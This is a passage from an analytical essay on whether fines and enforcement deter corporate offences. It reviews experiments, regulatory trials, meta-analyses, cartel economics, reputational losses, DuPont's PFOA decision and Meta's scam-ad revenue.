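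Leniency worked mainly by destroying trust. About 70% of players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel in the same round, and such pairs rarely colluded again. But average prices were no lower than with no law at all, because surviving cartels charged high prices. The figure of 7.0 somewhat exaggerates how high, since a price war that followed a report no longer counted as taking place inside a cartel. Only the reward clearly lowered prices. With it, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the round in which they formed. No pair exploited the scheme by taking turns to report and collect the reward, though companies with good lawyers might find ways to do so.

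In a follow-up published in 2015, the same four economists found that with leniency a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them on its own. Leniency should therefore be especially useful to a weak enforcer, because it relies on offenders to report each other rather than on investigators. However, it requires at least two offenders and a fine that the enforcer will collect. A company that neglects its own pipeline has no partner to report it, although an employee might. Fines in the experiment were certain to be collected, because players began with 1,000 points, none went bankrupt, and none could hire a lawyer. Werle's bank, whose fine has a ceiling, would have much less reason to confess.

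### What managers say they would do

In a laboratory experiment, the player who makes the decision also pays the fine, but in a company a manager decides and shareholders pay. Researchers cannot threaten randomly chosen managers with prosecution, so criminologists use vignettes, which are short stories about a manager considering an offence such as price-fixing or bribery. The criminologists vary the details and ask readers how likely they would be to commit the offence themselves.

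The American criminologist Sally Simpson has done much of this work. In 1996 she and Raymond Paternoster reported that the threat of punishment mattered mainly to respondents with weak moral objections to the offence, and made almost no difference to those who thought it seriously wrong. If managers really behave like this, an average over all of them understates how much the threat matters to the few who would otherwise offend.

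People face no consequences for their answers to a vignette, and few like to admit that they would pay a bribe. A vignette also draws the reader's attention to the risk of punishment. In *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine write that real corporate offenders often don't know how likely or severe punishment would be. A threat that sways someone reading a vignette may therefore be unknown to the manager it is meant to deter. Van Rooij and Fine also note that a later review by Simpson and colleagues found no consistent deterrent effect across 116 studies.

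### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

Trials on working factories avoid these problems. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they choose and pay the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

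In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years they assigned each of these plants an auditor. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, and between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees in the second, depending on their accuracy.

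Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest people. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut their emissions most.

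The legal penalties for polluting were the same for both groups, but the reform probably raised p, the chance of punishment in the models, by making the audits believable. It also stopped plants from escaping punishment by paying a friendly auditor for a clean report. This makes the trial more relevant to powerful offenders than the other experiments are, though paying an auditor is a cheap and simple kind of subversion. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from assigning the auditors, paying them differently or checking their work. The plants also lacked the power to block the reform. Gujarat's industry had gone to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports, and lost.

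During the same period, the four economists tested a more obvious remedy, inspecting plants more often, and reported the results in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, outlines the design under the same title. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received at least one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections. Yet total pollution fell only slightly, mainly because plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it.

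The economists explain why in Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*. The plants already had equipment that would have cut their emissions sharply, but they had little reason to run it because the regulator punished only extreme polluters, many of which it already knew about. It might make ten visits a year to each plant it expected to be among the dirtiest, but it inspected half of all plants less than once a year. The experiment's extra visits turned up many more ordinary violators, but no more plants emitting five or ten times the limit.

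The chance of punishment, p, is the chance of an inspection that finds the violation, multiplied by the chance that the regulator then imposes a penalty. If the regulator almost never penalizes the ordinary violators it finds, doubling the inspections leaves p close to zero. The economists estimate that inspections the regulator directs reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

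The trial also counts against Becker's proposal to save money by punishing fewer offenders more harshly. Gujarat's regulator could at least temporarily close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the economists suspect that it rarely punished anyone because the penalties were so harsh. They recommend milder but more certain penalties. Werle describes a similar reluctance to punish giant banks, but in Gujarat it protected ordinary factories, so an offender does not have to be powerful to benefit.

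### Workplaces chosen by lot

Random inspections did better at preventing injuries in the United States. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not selected. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

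Despite the word "randomized" in its title, the study was not quite a randomised trial. A US Department of Labor review with the same title classes it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The researchers lacked the list from which inspectors had drawn the 409 firms, so they built their own comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

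The same researchers later studied a true lottery. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and the study covers 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the work, reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by only 3% over four years, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07, where p is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance). Each inspection carried out prevented about 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400, or a little over $4,000 per injury prevented.

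The true effect was probably somewhat larger, and the cost per injury lower, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published article, estimates a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where inspections would help most. That fits the finding from Gujarat that the choice of whom to inspect matters at least as much as the number of visits. However, inspectors also point out hazards, so some employers may have made repairs because they learned of a danger, whether or not they feared a fine.

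The firms in these trials had little power over their regulators. The Gujarat audit trial excluded plants with more than about $2 million of capital, and a California firm with one site could not warn, as PG&E did, that a heavy penalty would raise the bills of millions of customers. Larger firms might respond more strongly, since they have more to lose and can afford better equipment, or less strongly, since they can contest an inspector's findings. A trial could settle this only if an enforcer randomly varied its treatment of very large companies. OSHA could choose at random from thousands of workplaces, but most countries have only a handful of giant banks or power companies, too few for a useful comparison even if a government agreed to try.

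## Statistical studies of enforcement against firms

Agencies keep records on far more firms than any trial could include, and on much larger ones. Since the 1970s, researchers have used these records to study whether firms that face more enforcement break fewer rules. The most thorough synthesis of their findings is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The reviewers searched 41 databases and websites and accepted almost any study design, from laboratory games to comparisons of official statistics. They sorted enforcement into types and averaged the effects within each type. The table gives their averages for companies, from studies that compared firms at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending.

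| Type of enforcement | Average correlation | Average difference between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Too few studies | 0.02 (5 studies) |
| Punishments, such as fines and prosecutions | 0.08 (10 studies) | 0.20 (5 studies) |
| Regulatory policies, such as inspections | −0.06 (18 studies) | 0.87* (8 studies) |
| Several types combined | 0.11* (6 studies) | Too few studies |

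(* Statistically significant at the 5% level.)

Across companies, individuals and regions, 16 of the review's 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 25. Only combining several types of enforcement had a consistent effect, and it was associated with less offending by both individuals and companies.

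Two of the larger numbers in the table look doubtful. The 0.20 for punishments averages five studies, four of which found more offending where there was more punishment. The average is positive only because of the fifth, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report on the accomplishments of its own enforcement. The 0.87 for regulatory policies comes from four studies that compared simple proportions and all found large effects. The other four studies of these policies, which used correlations or regressions, found effects close to zero or negative.

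Published counts of the studies in the review differ. Simpson and her colleagues found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough data to calculate an effect. The review's averages are based on 159 effect sizes, and one study could supply several. Simpson and her colleagues give the number of studies as 106 in their abstract, while van Rooij and Fine give it as 116. In the body of the review, 106 is the number of effect sizes from studies with statistical controls, so the figure in the abstract may be a count of effect sizes mislabelled as studies. Whichever total is right, a particular conclusion usually rests on fewer than ten studies.

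Two years later, four of the same researchers published a successor, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used a smaller set of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. The results were much the same. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that effect was inconsistent, while combined measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies. *What Works?* recommends regular inspections with some cooperation or education, within a mixture of measures. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite finds its conclusions credible within the limits of the data (Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*). However, he has long argued for mixing persuasion with punishment, and *What Works?* cites his work in support, so he is not a neutral judge. In its evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation,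 rates the review by Simpson and colleagues as high confidence and *What Works?* as low confidence.

The result on combined measures does not necessarily show that using several at once deters more offending, because the 2014 review also included studies in this category that merged several measures into one score. For example, a survey might add a manager's answers about the likelihood of prosecution to her answers about the likelihood of inspection. Such a score probably captures the overall threat of enforcement more accurately than either set of answers alone, which would strengthen its correlation with offending even if no firm faced an unusual mixture of measures. A correlation of 0.11 is also small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in offending.

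CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website on what works in criminal justice, rates legal strategies for deterring corporate crime "Ineffective". It bases this rating on three of the averages for companies: the one for laws, and the correlations for punishments and for regulatory policies. It does not list the two significant results for companies, which were for the combined measures and the eight group comparisons of regulatory policy. More importantly, failing to find a consistent effect in a few mismatched studies does not show that there is no effect, and Simpson and her colleagues called their own findings inconclusive.

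### Why weaker studies found larger effects

In the Campbell review, non-experimental studies found stronger deterrence than experiments did, and studies without statistical controls found stronger deterrence than those with them. Older studies also tended to find stronger deterrence than recent ones. A likely reason is that a simple comparison can't separate the effect of a fine from the effects of whatever else happened at the same time. Prosecution brings bad publicity, for instance, and the publicity may change the firm's behaviour rather than the fine. An agency that reports its own successes may also choose the years or industries that went well. Journals' preference for striking results does not seem to explain the pattern, because in most categories unpublished studies found stronger effects than published ones.

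Weak designs can also hide deterrence, because regulators concentrate on the firms they already suspect. In a study of workplace safety violations by American paper, oil and steel companies, each company's violations fell in the years after it had been cited. Comparing different companies hid this decline, because those with more past violations also had more later ones. The Campbell review's comparison of designs is also based on only two categories of study, so it does not establish a general rule that better methods find less deterrence.

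Pooling is also a problem, because the review averages studies of price-fixing, toxic spills, tax evasion and rules about employees' commuting, and there is little reason to expect a fine to work equally well on all of them. Four of the reviewers later used their own data to make this criticism. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) argue that differences in method between such studies may mean that they measure different things, in which case their average has no clear meaning. Braithwaite also objects to using recorded violations as the outcome, because they are only a rough guide to what governments want, which is fewer deaths and injuries and less pollution.

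### What the pooled studies show about size

Simpson and her colleagues planned to check whether enforcement worked differently on firms with more employees or higher profits, but too few studies reported these figures. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020), the plan for an update, includes a comparison of big and small firms. The researchers hoped to report by August 2021, but no results seem to have appeared. The largest collection of evidence on corporate deterrence therefore does not show whether deterrence weakens as firms grow.

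There is better evidence on whether large firms offend more. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time, some for decades. The most common finding was that larger companies were more likely to offend. But a company with fifty factories has more opportunities to break rules than a company with one, and probably gets more visits from inspectors. In one of the studies, firms with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but a lower violation rate. Other studies found no relationship between size and offending.

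Offending is concentrated in a minority of companies. Among 567 Dutch companies handling hazardous chemicals, 11% committed about a third of the violations that regulators detected over 15 years. Among 3,385 large and medium-sized American companies, nearly 85% faced no or almost no cases between 1996 and 2013. Kluin and her colleagues found the evidence on deterrence limited and mixed. A new law or a criminal sanction reduced reoffending in some studies, but sanctions made little difference in others. Persistent offending does not show that a company is too powerful to deter, since a badly run firm of modest size could have the same record.

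### Paper mills that watched their neighbours

Most of the pooled studies measure whether a punished firm behaves better afterwards and leave out general deterrence, the effect on other firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured both. They followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report every month how much organic waste and solid matter they released into rivers. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills reported 423 violations. Regulators imposed only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

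Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds at mills across the state. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had. Shimshack and Ward infer that a fine changed what operators at all the mills believed about their regulator. The effect faded to a reduction of about 27% in the second year. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

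The result is hard to reconcile with the deterrence condition if one uses the average expected penalty. Regulators fined roughly one violation in 18, so a violation cost about $2,700 on average, a trivial sum for a mill of this size. Shimshack and Ward suggest that the mills may have feared worse relations with the regulator or bad publicity more than the fine. The mills may also have thought that a regulator that had just fined someone was much more likely to do so again. The size of the fine mattered less than the fact that one had been imposed. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only 0.11%, which, if extended to larger changes, implies that doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. Raising the perceived chance of punishment seems to have deterred violations far more than raising the penalty, contrary to Becker's proposal for rare and heavy fines.

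The study's results also depended heavily on the method. In a simple analysis, mills that had been fined or inspected seemed more likely than others to violate again. When Shimshack and Ward accounted for regulators' tendency to target the worst mills, fines no longer seemed to increase violations, and inspections turned out to reduce them.

The Campbell review reports their result as a correlation of 0.15, which looks small, but correlations are a poor measure of how well fines prevent rare events. The mills exceeded their limits in only about 1.2% of monthly readings. If half of all readings followed a fine, and fines cut violations by two thirds, the correlation between fines and compliance would still be only about 0.06. Some of the small averages in the review may therefore conceal large reductions in violations, though others may not.

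There were only twenty-four fines, and regulators did not impose them at random. They may have fined mills after unusually bad spells that would have ended anyway. However, bad spells in the data lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. The mills also reported their own pollution, and a fine might have led them to lie. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported violations rose when an inspector was present, as they should if mills usually hid them, and found no sign that they did.

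*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, reviews the wider literature and is less favourable, concluding that financial penalties seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high. The fines on paper mills also worked only in the short term, but they were not very high.

Shimshack and Ward found that smaller mills violated their limits more often than larger ones, but they used production capacity only as a control and did not test whether larger mills responded less to fines. A mill's capacity also does not measure its owner's power, since a small mill may belong to a company with a large legal department.

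### Escalation and publicity

If fines work partly by changing expectations, a regulator might deter more violations by threatening repeat offenders with larger fines than by imposing more fines. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA charges repeat offenders higher fines and can designate a plant a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny. A plant with a violation on its record then has more to lose from another. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modelled when plants invest in cleaner equipment, fitted the model to enforcement data, and simulated enforcement without escalation. If regulators collected the same total in fines but ignored each plant's history, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. Holding pollution steady would require more than six times as much in fines.

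Although these simulations depend on plants looking ahead as the model assumes, they suggest an answer to the subversion problem in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Large fines give a firm a strong reason to fight, but when penalties escalate, most plants never face a large fine because the prospect is enough to make them invest. The main figures are averages over all plants and do not compare large companies with small ones. Large companies might have an advantage if regulators count violations plant by plant, because a company with fifty plants could then commit a first offence at each one.

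Publicity is another cheap way to spread the effect of a penalty. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares what happened around workplaces just above and just below the threshold. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is unlikely to differ much from one with a $39,000 penalty except in the publicity, so the comparison is nearly as good as an experiment. After a press release, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

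He thinks employers mainly worried about how their workers would respond. If so, publicity should deter less where workers have little power to leave or bargain. His main estimates concern neighbouring workplaces and do not show whether giant employers reacted as strongly as small ones. They may also overstate what OSHA could gain by issuing many more press releases, since each would probably attract less attention.

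### When companies can leave the bill behind

Economists have tested the judgment-proof problem more directly than most other parts of deterrence theory. One test uses the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's chemical plant. The court held that a parent company is liable only if it ran the polluting facility itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies, not merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable more readily, so the decision gave parents there new protection and changed little elsewhere.

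Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. Where parent companies gained protection, toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The plants seem to have invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and their output did not increase. The rise in emissions varied with firms' risk of insolvency, as the judgment-proof model predicts, and with how they paid their executives.

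Deterrence is weaker here because of the legal structure of corporate groups, some of them very large. The effect is modest, which suggests that most of the care these plants took had other causes, such as permits, inspections or the risk to the subsidiary's own assets. Kluin and her colleagues report that subsidiaries committed most of the offences in one study of corporate groups. Parent companies may have been deliberately shielding their assets, or the pattern may arise simply because subsidiaries run the factories.

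Texas, by contrast, closed the gap. Oil and gas producers must plug their wells and clean up their sites, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state with the cost. In the early 2000s Texas began to require producers to buy bonds, a form of insurance that pays for the cleanup if the producer does not. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Much of the production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost drilling stopped, because it had been profitable only while drillers could avoid the cleanup costs.

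Boomhower, in one of the few studies that compare firms by size, found that liability had failed to deter the small ones. The finding supports Shavell's model, in which a richer firm takes more care because it has more to lose. It does not show how well liability works on the largest oil companies, which could afford to pay for an abandoned well but also to spend years in court over a much larger claim.

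### Whether crime pays for cartels

Economists have tried to quantify the deterrence condition for price-fixing. To do this, they need to know the chance of punishment and the cartel's gain, which is mainly the overcharge (the amount by which it raises prices above the competitive level). Both are hard to observe because the available records cover only cartels that were caught.

The standard estimate of a cartel's chance of detection comes from Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*. They used the starting dates and lifetimes of cartels that the US government had prosecuted since 1961 to estimate how quickly it found them. They concluded that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught in any given year. This is an upper limit because the data cover only cartels that the government eventually found, and some are presumably never found.

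In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor and Robert Lande compared the gains from price-fixing with all the penalties under American law, including fines, damages paid to customers and prison for managers. They concluded that penalties were only 9% to 21% as large as they should be, and recommended raising them about fivefold. They argued in part that cartels overcharge by more than the 10% assumed in American sentencing guidelines. The median overcharge in Connor's surveys of published estimates is well above 20%.

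Critics dispute both the overcharge estimates and the way the probability of detection is used. In *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (2015), Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni argue that the published estimates vary in quality and that some are implausibly large. After correcting for this, they put the average overcharge at about 15% to 16%. With Marie-Laure Allain and Jean-Pierre Ponssard, they also object that other economists treat the annual probability of detection as the probability over a cartel's whole life. If a cartel has a constant 15% chance of being detected each year, its chance of being detected within five years is 56%.

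The disagreement makes a large difference to the fine needed to deter a cartel. Suppose a cartel lasts five years and raises its members' profits by 23% of their sales. If the chance of punishment over that period is 25%, the fine has to be at least 92% of five years' sales. If the extra profit is 15% and the chance is 56%, a fine of 27% is enough. The second calculation probably understates the fine needed, since it treats Bryant and Eckard's ceiling as the actual chance of punishment. It also assumes that the authority counts all five years' sales when it sets the fine.

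These estimates are for the average cartel, so they do not show whether a large member is less likely to be caught or pays a smaller share of its gain. One legal limit makes large, diversified companies easier to deter than specialised ones. The European Commission cannot fine a company more than 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover. A firm that sells only the product whose price it fixed reaches this cap quickly, whereas a conglomerate with the same sales of that product can face a much larger fine.

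### Lost reputation

Fines may be a small part of what a company loses when its misconduct becomes public. Economists use share prices to estimate the reputational loss, which is the value of the business that investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less. They add up the fall in the company's market value when the news comes out, then subtract the fines, damages and legal costs that investors could expect.

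*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008), separates legal penalties from reputational losses for 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. The estimate of reputational loss excludes the fall in share price that only reversed the inflation caused by false accounts. For every dollar of that inflation, the company lost the dollar itself, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

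John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, had cleaner data because British financial regulators at the time did not announce a case until they imposed the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and the fine together, whereas in the American cases the news had often leaked out over months. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. Companies that had wronged their customers or investors lost heavily, but those that had harmed only people who did no business with them suffered no such loss.

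The reason is that a customer who learns that a bank cheated other customers has grounds to leave it, while one who learns that it was careless about money laundering may get exactly the same service as before. Pollution is similar. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they incurred in legal penalties, so damage to reputation can explain little of the loss. Johnson's results on press releases are consistent with this explanation, since an unsafe workplace endangers the workers its employer needs to keep.

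So the market adds most to the penalty when victims can take their business elsewhere, and least when the harm falls on strangers, where nearly all the deterrence has to come from fines and liability. The estimates need some caution, because reputational loss is whatever remains after the subtractions. It therefore includes any other bad news that investors infer, such as weak management or lower profits now that the company must obey the rules. Counting those lower profits treats the end of the illegal gain as a loss of reputation.

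Both of the main studies use only companies listed on a stock exchange, so neither allows a comparison with small private firms. Even among listed companies, the dollar amounts are weak evidence of whether reputation restrains the most powerful. A well-known brand may have more to lose than an obscure supplier, but a company suffers the reputational penalty only if someone stops doing business with it, and PG&E's customers could not switch to another company's wires.

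## Internal company documents that weigh penalties against profit

Internal documents sometimes show whether anyone at a company compared a penalty with the profit, whereas violation counts and share prices can show only that the penalty failed to stop the company. If large companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business, as critics often say, some managers should have written that comparison down. The best-known documents come from DuPont, Meta and Ford, and only Meta's contain anything close to such a comparison.

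### DuPont's choice in 1984

From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 1984 the company's scientists knew this and knew that PFOA was toxic to animals. That year DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it. In May the heads of the company's business units met to decide what to do.

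*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from thousands of documents made public by lawsuits. A memo of the meeting listed the yearly profit at stake, $100 million to $200 million, and the price of an incinerator that would destroy the waste. The paper calculates what each of the managers' three options was worth in 1984.

| Option | Consequence for DuPont, at its 1984 value |
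|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | Lose profits of $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Keep using PFOA and reduce the pollution | Keep the profits and pay $18.8 million for the incinerator |
| Keep using PFOA and do nothing about the pollution | Keep the profits and risk penalties of about $100 million |

DuPont's medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but the managers chose to carry on without the incinerator, and the company more than doubled production. For society, the incinerator was clearly the better choice. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm at $369 million, about twenty times the incinerator's cost, even though they counted only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts.

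DuPont saved $18.8 million by not building an incinerator. A $100 million penalty would have made building it worthwhile for shareholders only if the chance of punishment was at least 18.8/100, or about 19%. Even certain punishment would not have made it worthwhile to stop using PFOA, because the profits from using it were many times larger than the penalty.

DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in penalties. In 2005 it settled a class action for $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid $16.5 million for withholding information from the EPA. In 2017, 33 years after the meeting, it paid $670 million to settle about 3,500 personal injury claims. The total was worth about $100 million when discounted to 1984 at the interest rate of the time, 9.8%.

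DuPont paid a large part of the $1 billion around 2005, well before the end of the 33-year delay that Shapira and Zingales describe. At a discount rate of 9.8%, $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984, less than the actual payments were worth. In that case, leaving out the incinerator would have been profitable at any chance of punishment below about 41%. If every payment had instead come ten years earlier than it did, the threshold would have fallen to 7.4%.

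The 19% threshold is a rough estimate. Ten-year government bonds paid 13.5% in May 1984, and at that rate the same method gives about 27%. The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont the entire penalty, although the company had already been releasing PFOA for 33 years. If some of the penalty was unavoidable by then, the incinerator was worth less to shareholders and the threshold was higher. Including damage to DuPont's reputation, which the calculation leaves out, would lower the threshold.

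### What the managers expected

Nobody seems to have written down what chance of punishment the managers had in mind, and Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they cannot confirm it. They argue that it was probably below 19%, because DuPont was caught only through a series of unlikely events:

- Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took the case of a farming family whose cattle had died beside a DuPont landfill.
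- DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid e-mails without realizing that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a dangerous substance claim the cost of medical checks before they became ill.
- After the class action, the plaintiffs' lawyers used $70 million to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. The resulting study of about 65,000 people linked PFOA to the six diseases.

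If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%. That covers only one route to discovery, and any single route looks unlikely in hindsight. A manager in 1984 would have had to add up the chances of every route, including a leak or an announcement by 3M, which supplied the chemical. The response to a 1991 EPA offer is better evidence that a manager in 1984 would have had good reason to expect to escape detection. The EPA offered chemical companies lower penalties for reporting risks they had kept to themselves, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

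The managers may also have expected no large penalty because they expected no serious harm. The meeting memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, and that insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". However, they date that phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is not evidence of what managers expected in 1984.

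DuPont was more careful with its own workers than with the plant's neighbours. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats, DuPont moved women out of the PFOA unit. It monitored seven pregnant workers and found that two of their babies had birth defects in the eyes and nostrils. It did not warn the neighbours. This behaviour is consistent with a fear of being found out, since workers could connect an illness to the plant more easily than neighbours who had never heard of PFOA, but also with a belief that small amounts in drinking water were harmless.

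The papers therefore show that polluting could have been profitable for DuPont's shareholders even if the managers had foreseen the full penalty, but not that the managers made this calculation.

### Why lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together

A large company faces lawsuits, regulators and damage to its reputation all at once. At DuPont, all three threats depended on outsiders learning about the harm, and the company controlled most of the information, so all three could fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in eight.

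People could not sue DuPont over PFOA in their water if they did not know it was there. One of the company's lawyers held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about the chemical. In 1991, company scientists asked for money to study its effects, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994, the recipients of a memo on those effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

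Regulators knew little more than the public. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. Its own guideline for PFOA in drinking water was one part per billion. After the farmers began to suspect the plant, a team that DuPont and the regulator had jointly appointed raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. DuPont also hired former regulators.

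DuPont's reputation could suffer only once the story was out, which was too late to affect the people in charge in 1984. Serious press coverage began in 2003, by which time 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases and found no sign that the coverage had harmed the business executives who made the decision. The victims were also mostly neighbours rather than customers, and studies of share prices show that companies lose little reputation when they harm people they don't do business with.

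DuPont's local importance made concealment easier. It was the largest employer and the main advertiser around the plant. Neighbours shunned the farmers who sued, and victims could not interest local journalists in the story. One employee later said he had kept quiet because he needed his pay. A small polluter would have had much less of this protection.

A larger fine would not have solved the problem, and it would have given DuPont a stronger reason to hide what it knew. Shapira and Zingales instead recommend rewards for employees who report pollution, and interest on damages that companies pay late. Most American states cap such interest, and most courts award simple rather than compound interest. Over 33 years at 9.8%, simple interest would multiply a debt by about four, and compound interest by about 22.

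DuPont and its successors face new claims. In July 2026 New York sued 3M, DuPont and DuPont's spin-off companies over consumer products containing PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA (Borst, 2026, *New York sues 'forever chemical' giants over consumer risk*). In August a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to list PFOA as a hazardous substance, which makes polluters liable for cleanup costs (Leopold, Phillips and colleagues, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS*). These cases might still deter companies choosing chemicals today. They could have done little to deter DuPont in 1984, when a further $1 billion due in 2026 would have been worth about $20 million, roughly the price of the incinerator.

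### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, compared its revenue with likely fines much more directly. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025), which draws on internal documents, reports that in late 2024 the company projected that about 10% of its yearly revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. These included fake investment schemes, illegal online casinos and banned medical products.

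Meta estimated that scam advertisements with a higher legal risk alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months, Reuters reported. Staff expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion and concluded that these would be far smaller than the revenue from fraudulent advertising, according to *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. At that rate, the higher-risk advertisements would bring in $1 billion in less than two months.

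But G, the gain from the violation, is what Meta would lose by removing the advertisements, which is not quite the same as the revenue or profit they bring in. The loss is reduced because Meta can often sell the space to another advertiser, perhaps at a lower price, and because scams may drive away users and honest businesses. But a filter strict enough to stop most scams would also block some legitimate advertisements, which would add to the loss.

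If removing the riskier advertisements cost Meta 20% of the revenue from them, it would lose $1.4 billion a year, more than the largest fine it expected. At a 10% loss, or $700 million a year, a $1 billion fine would outweigh the gain from keeping the advertisements only if it came more often than about every 17 months. The documents therefore make it plausible that the fines were too small, but do not prove it.

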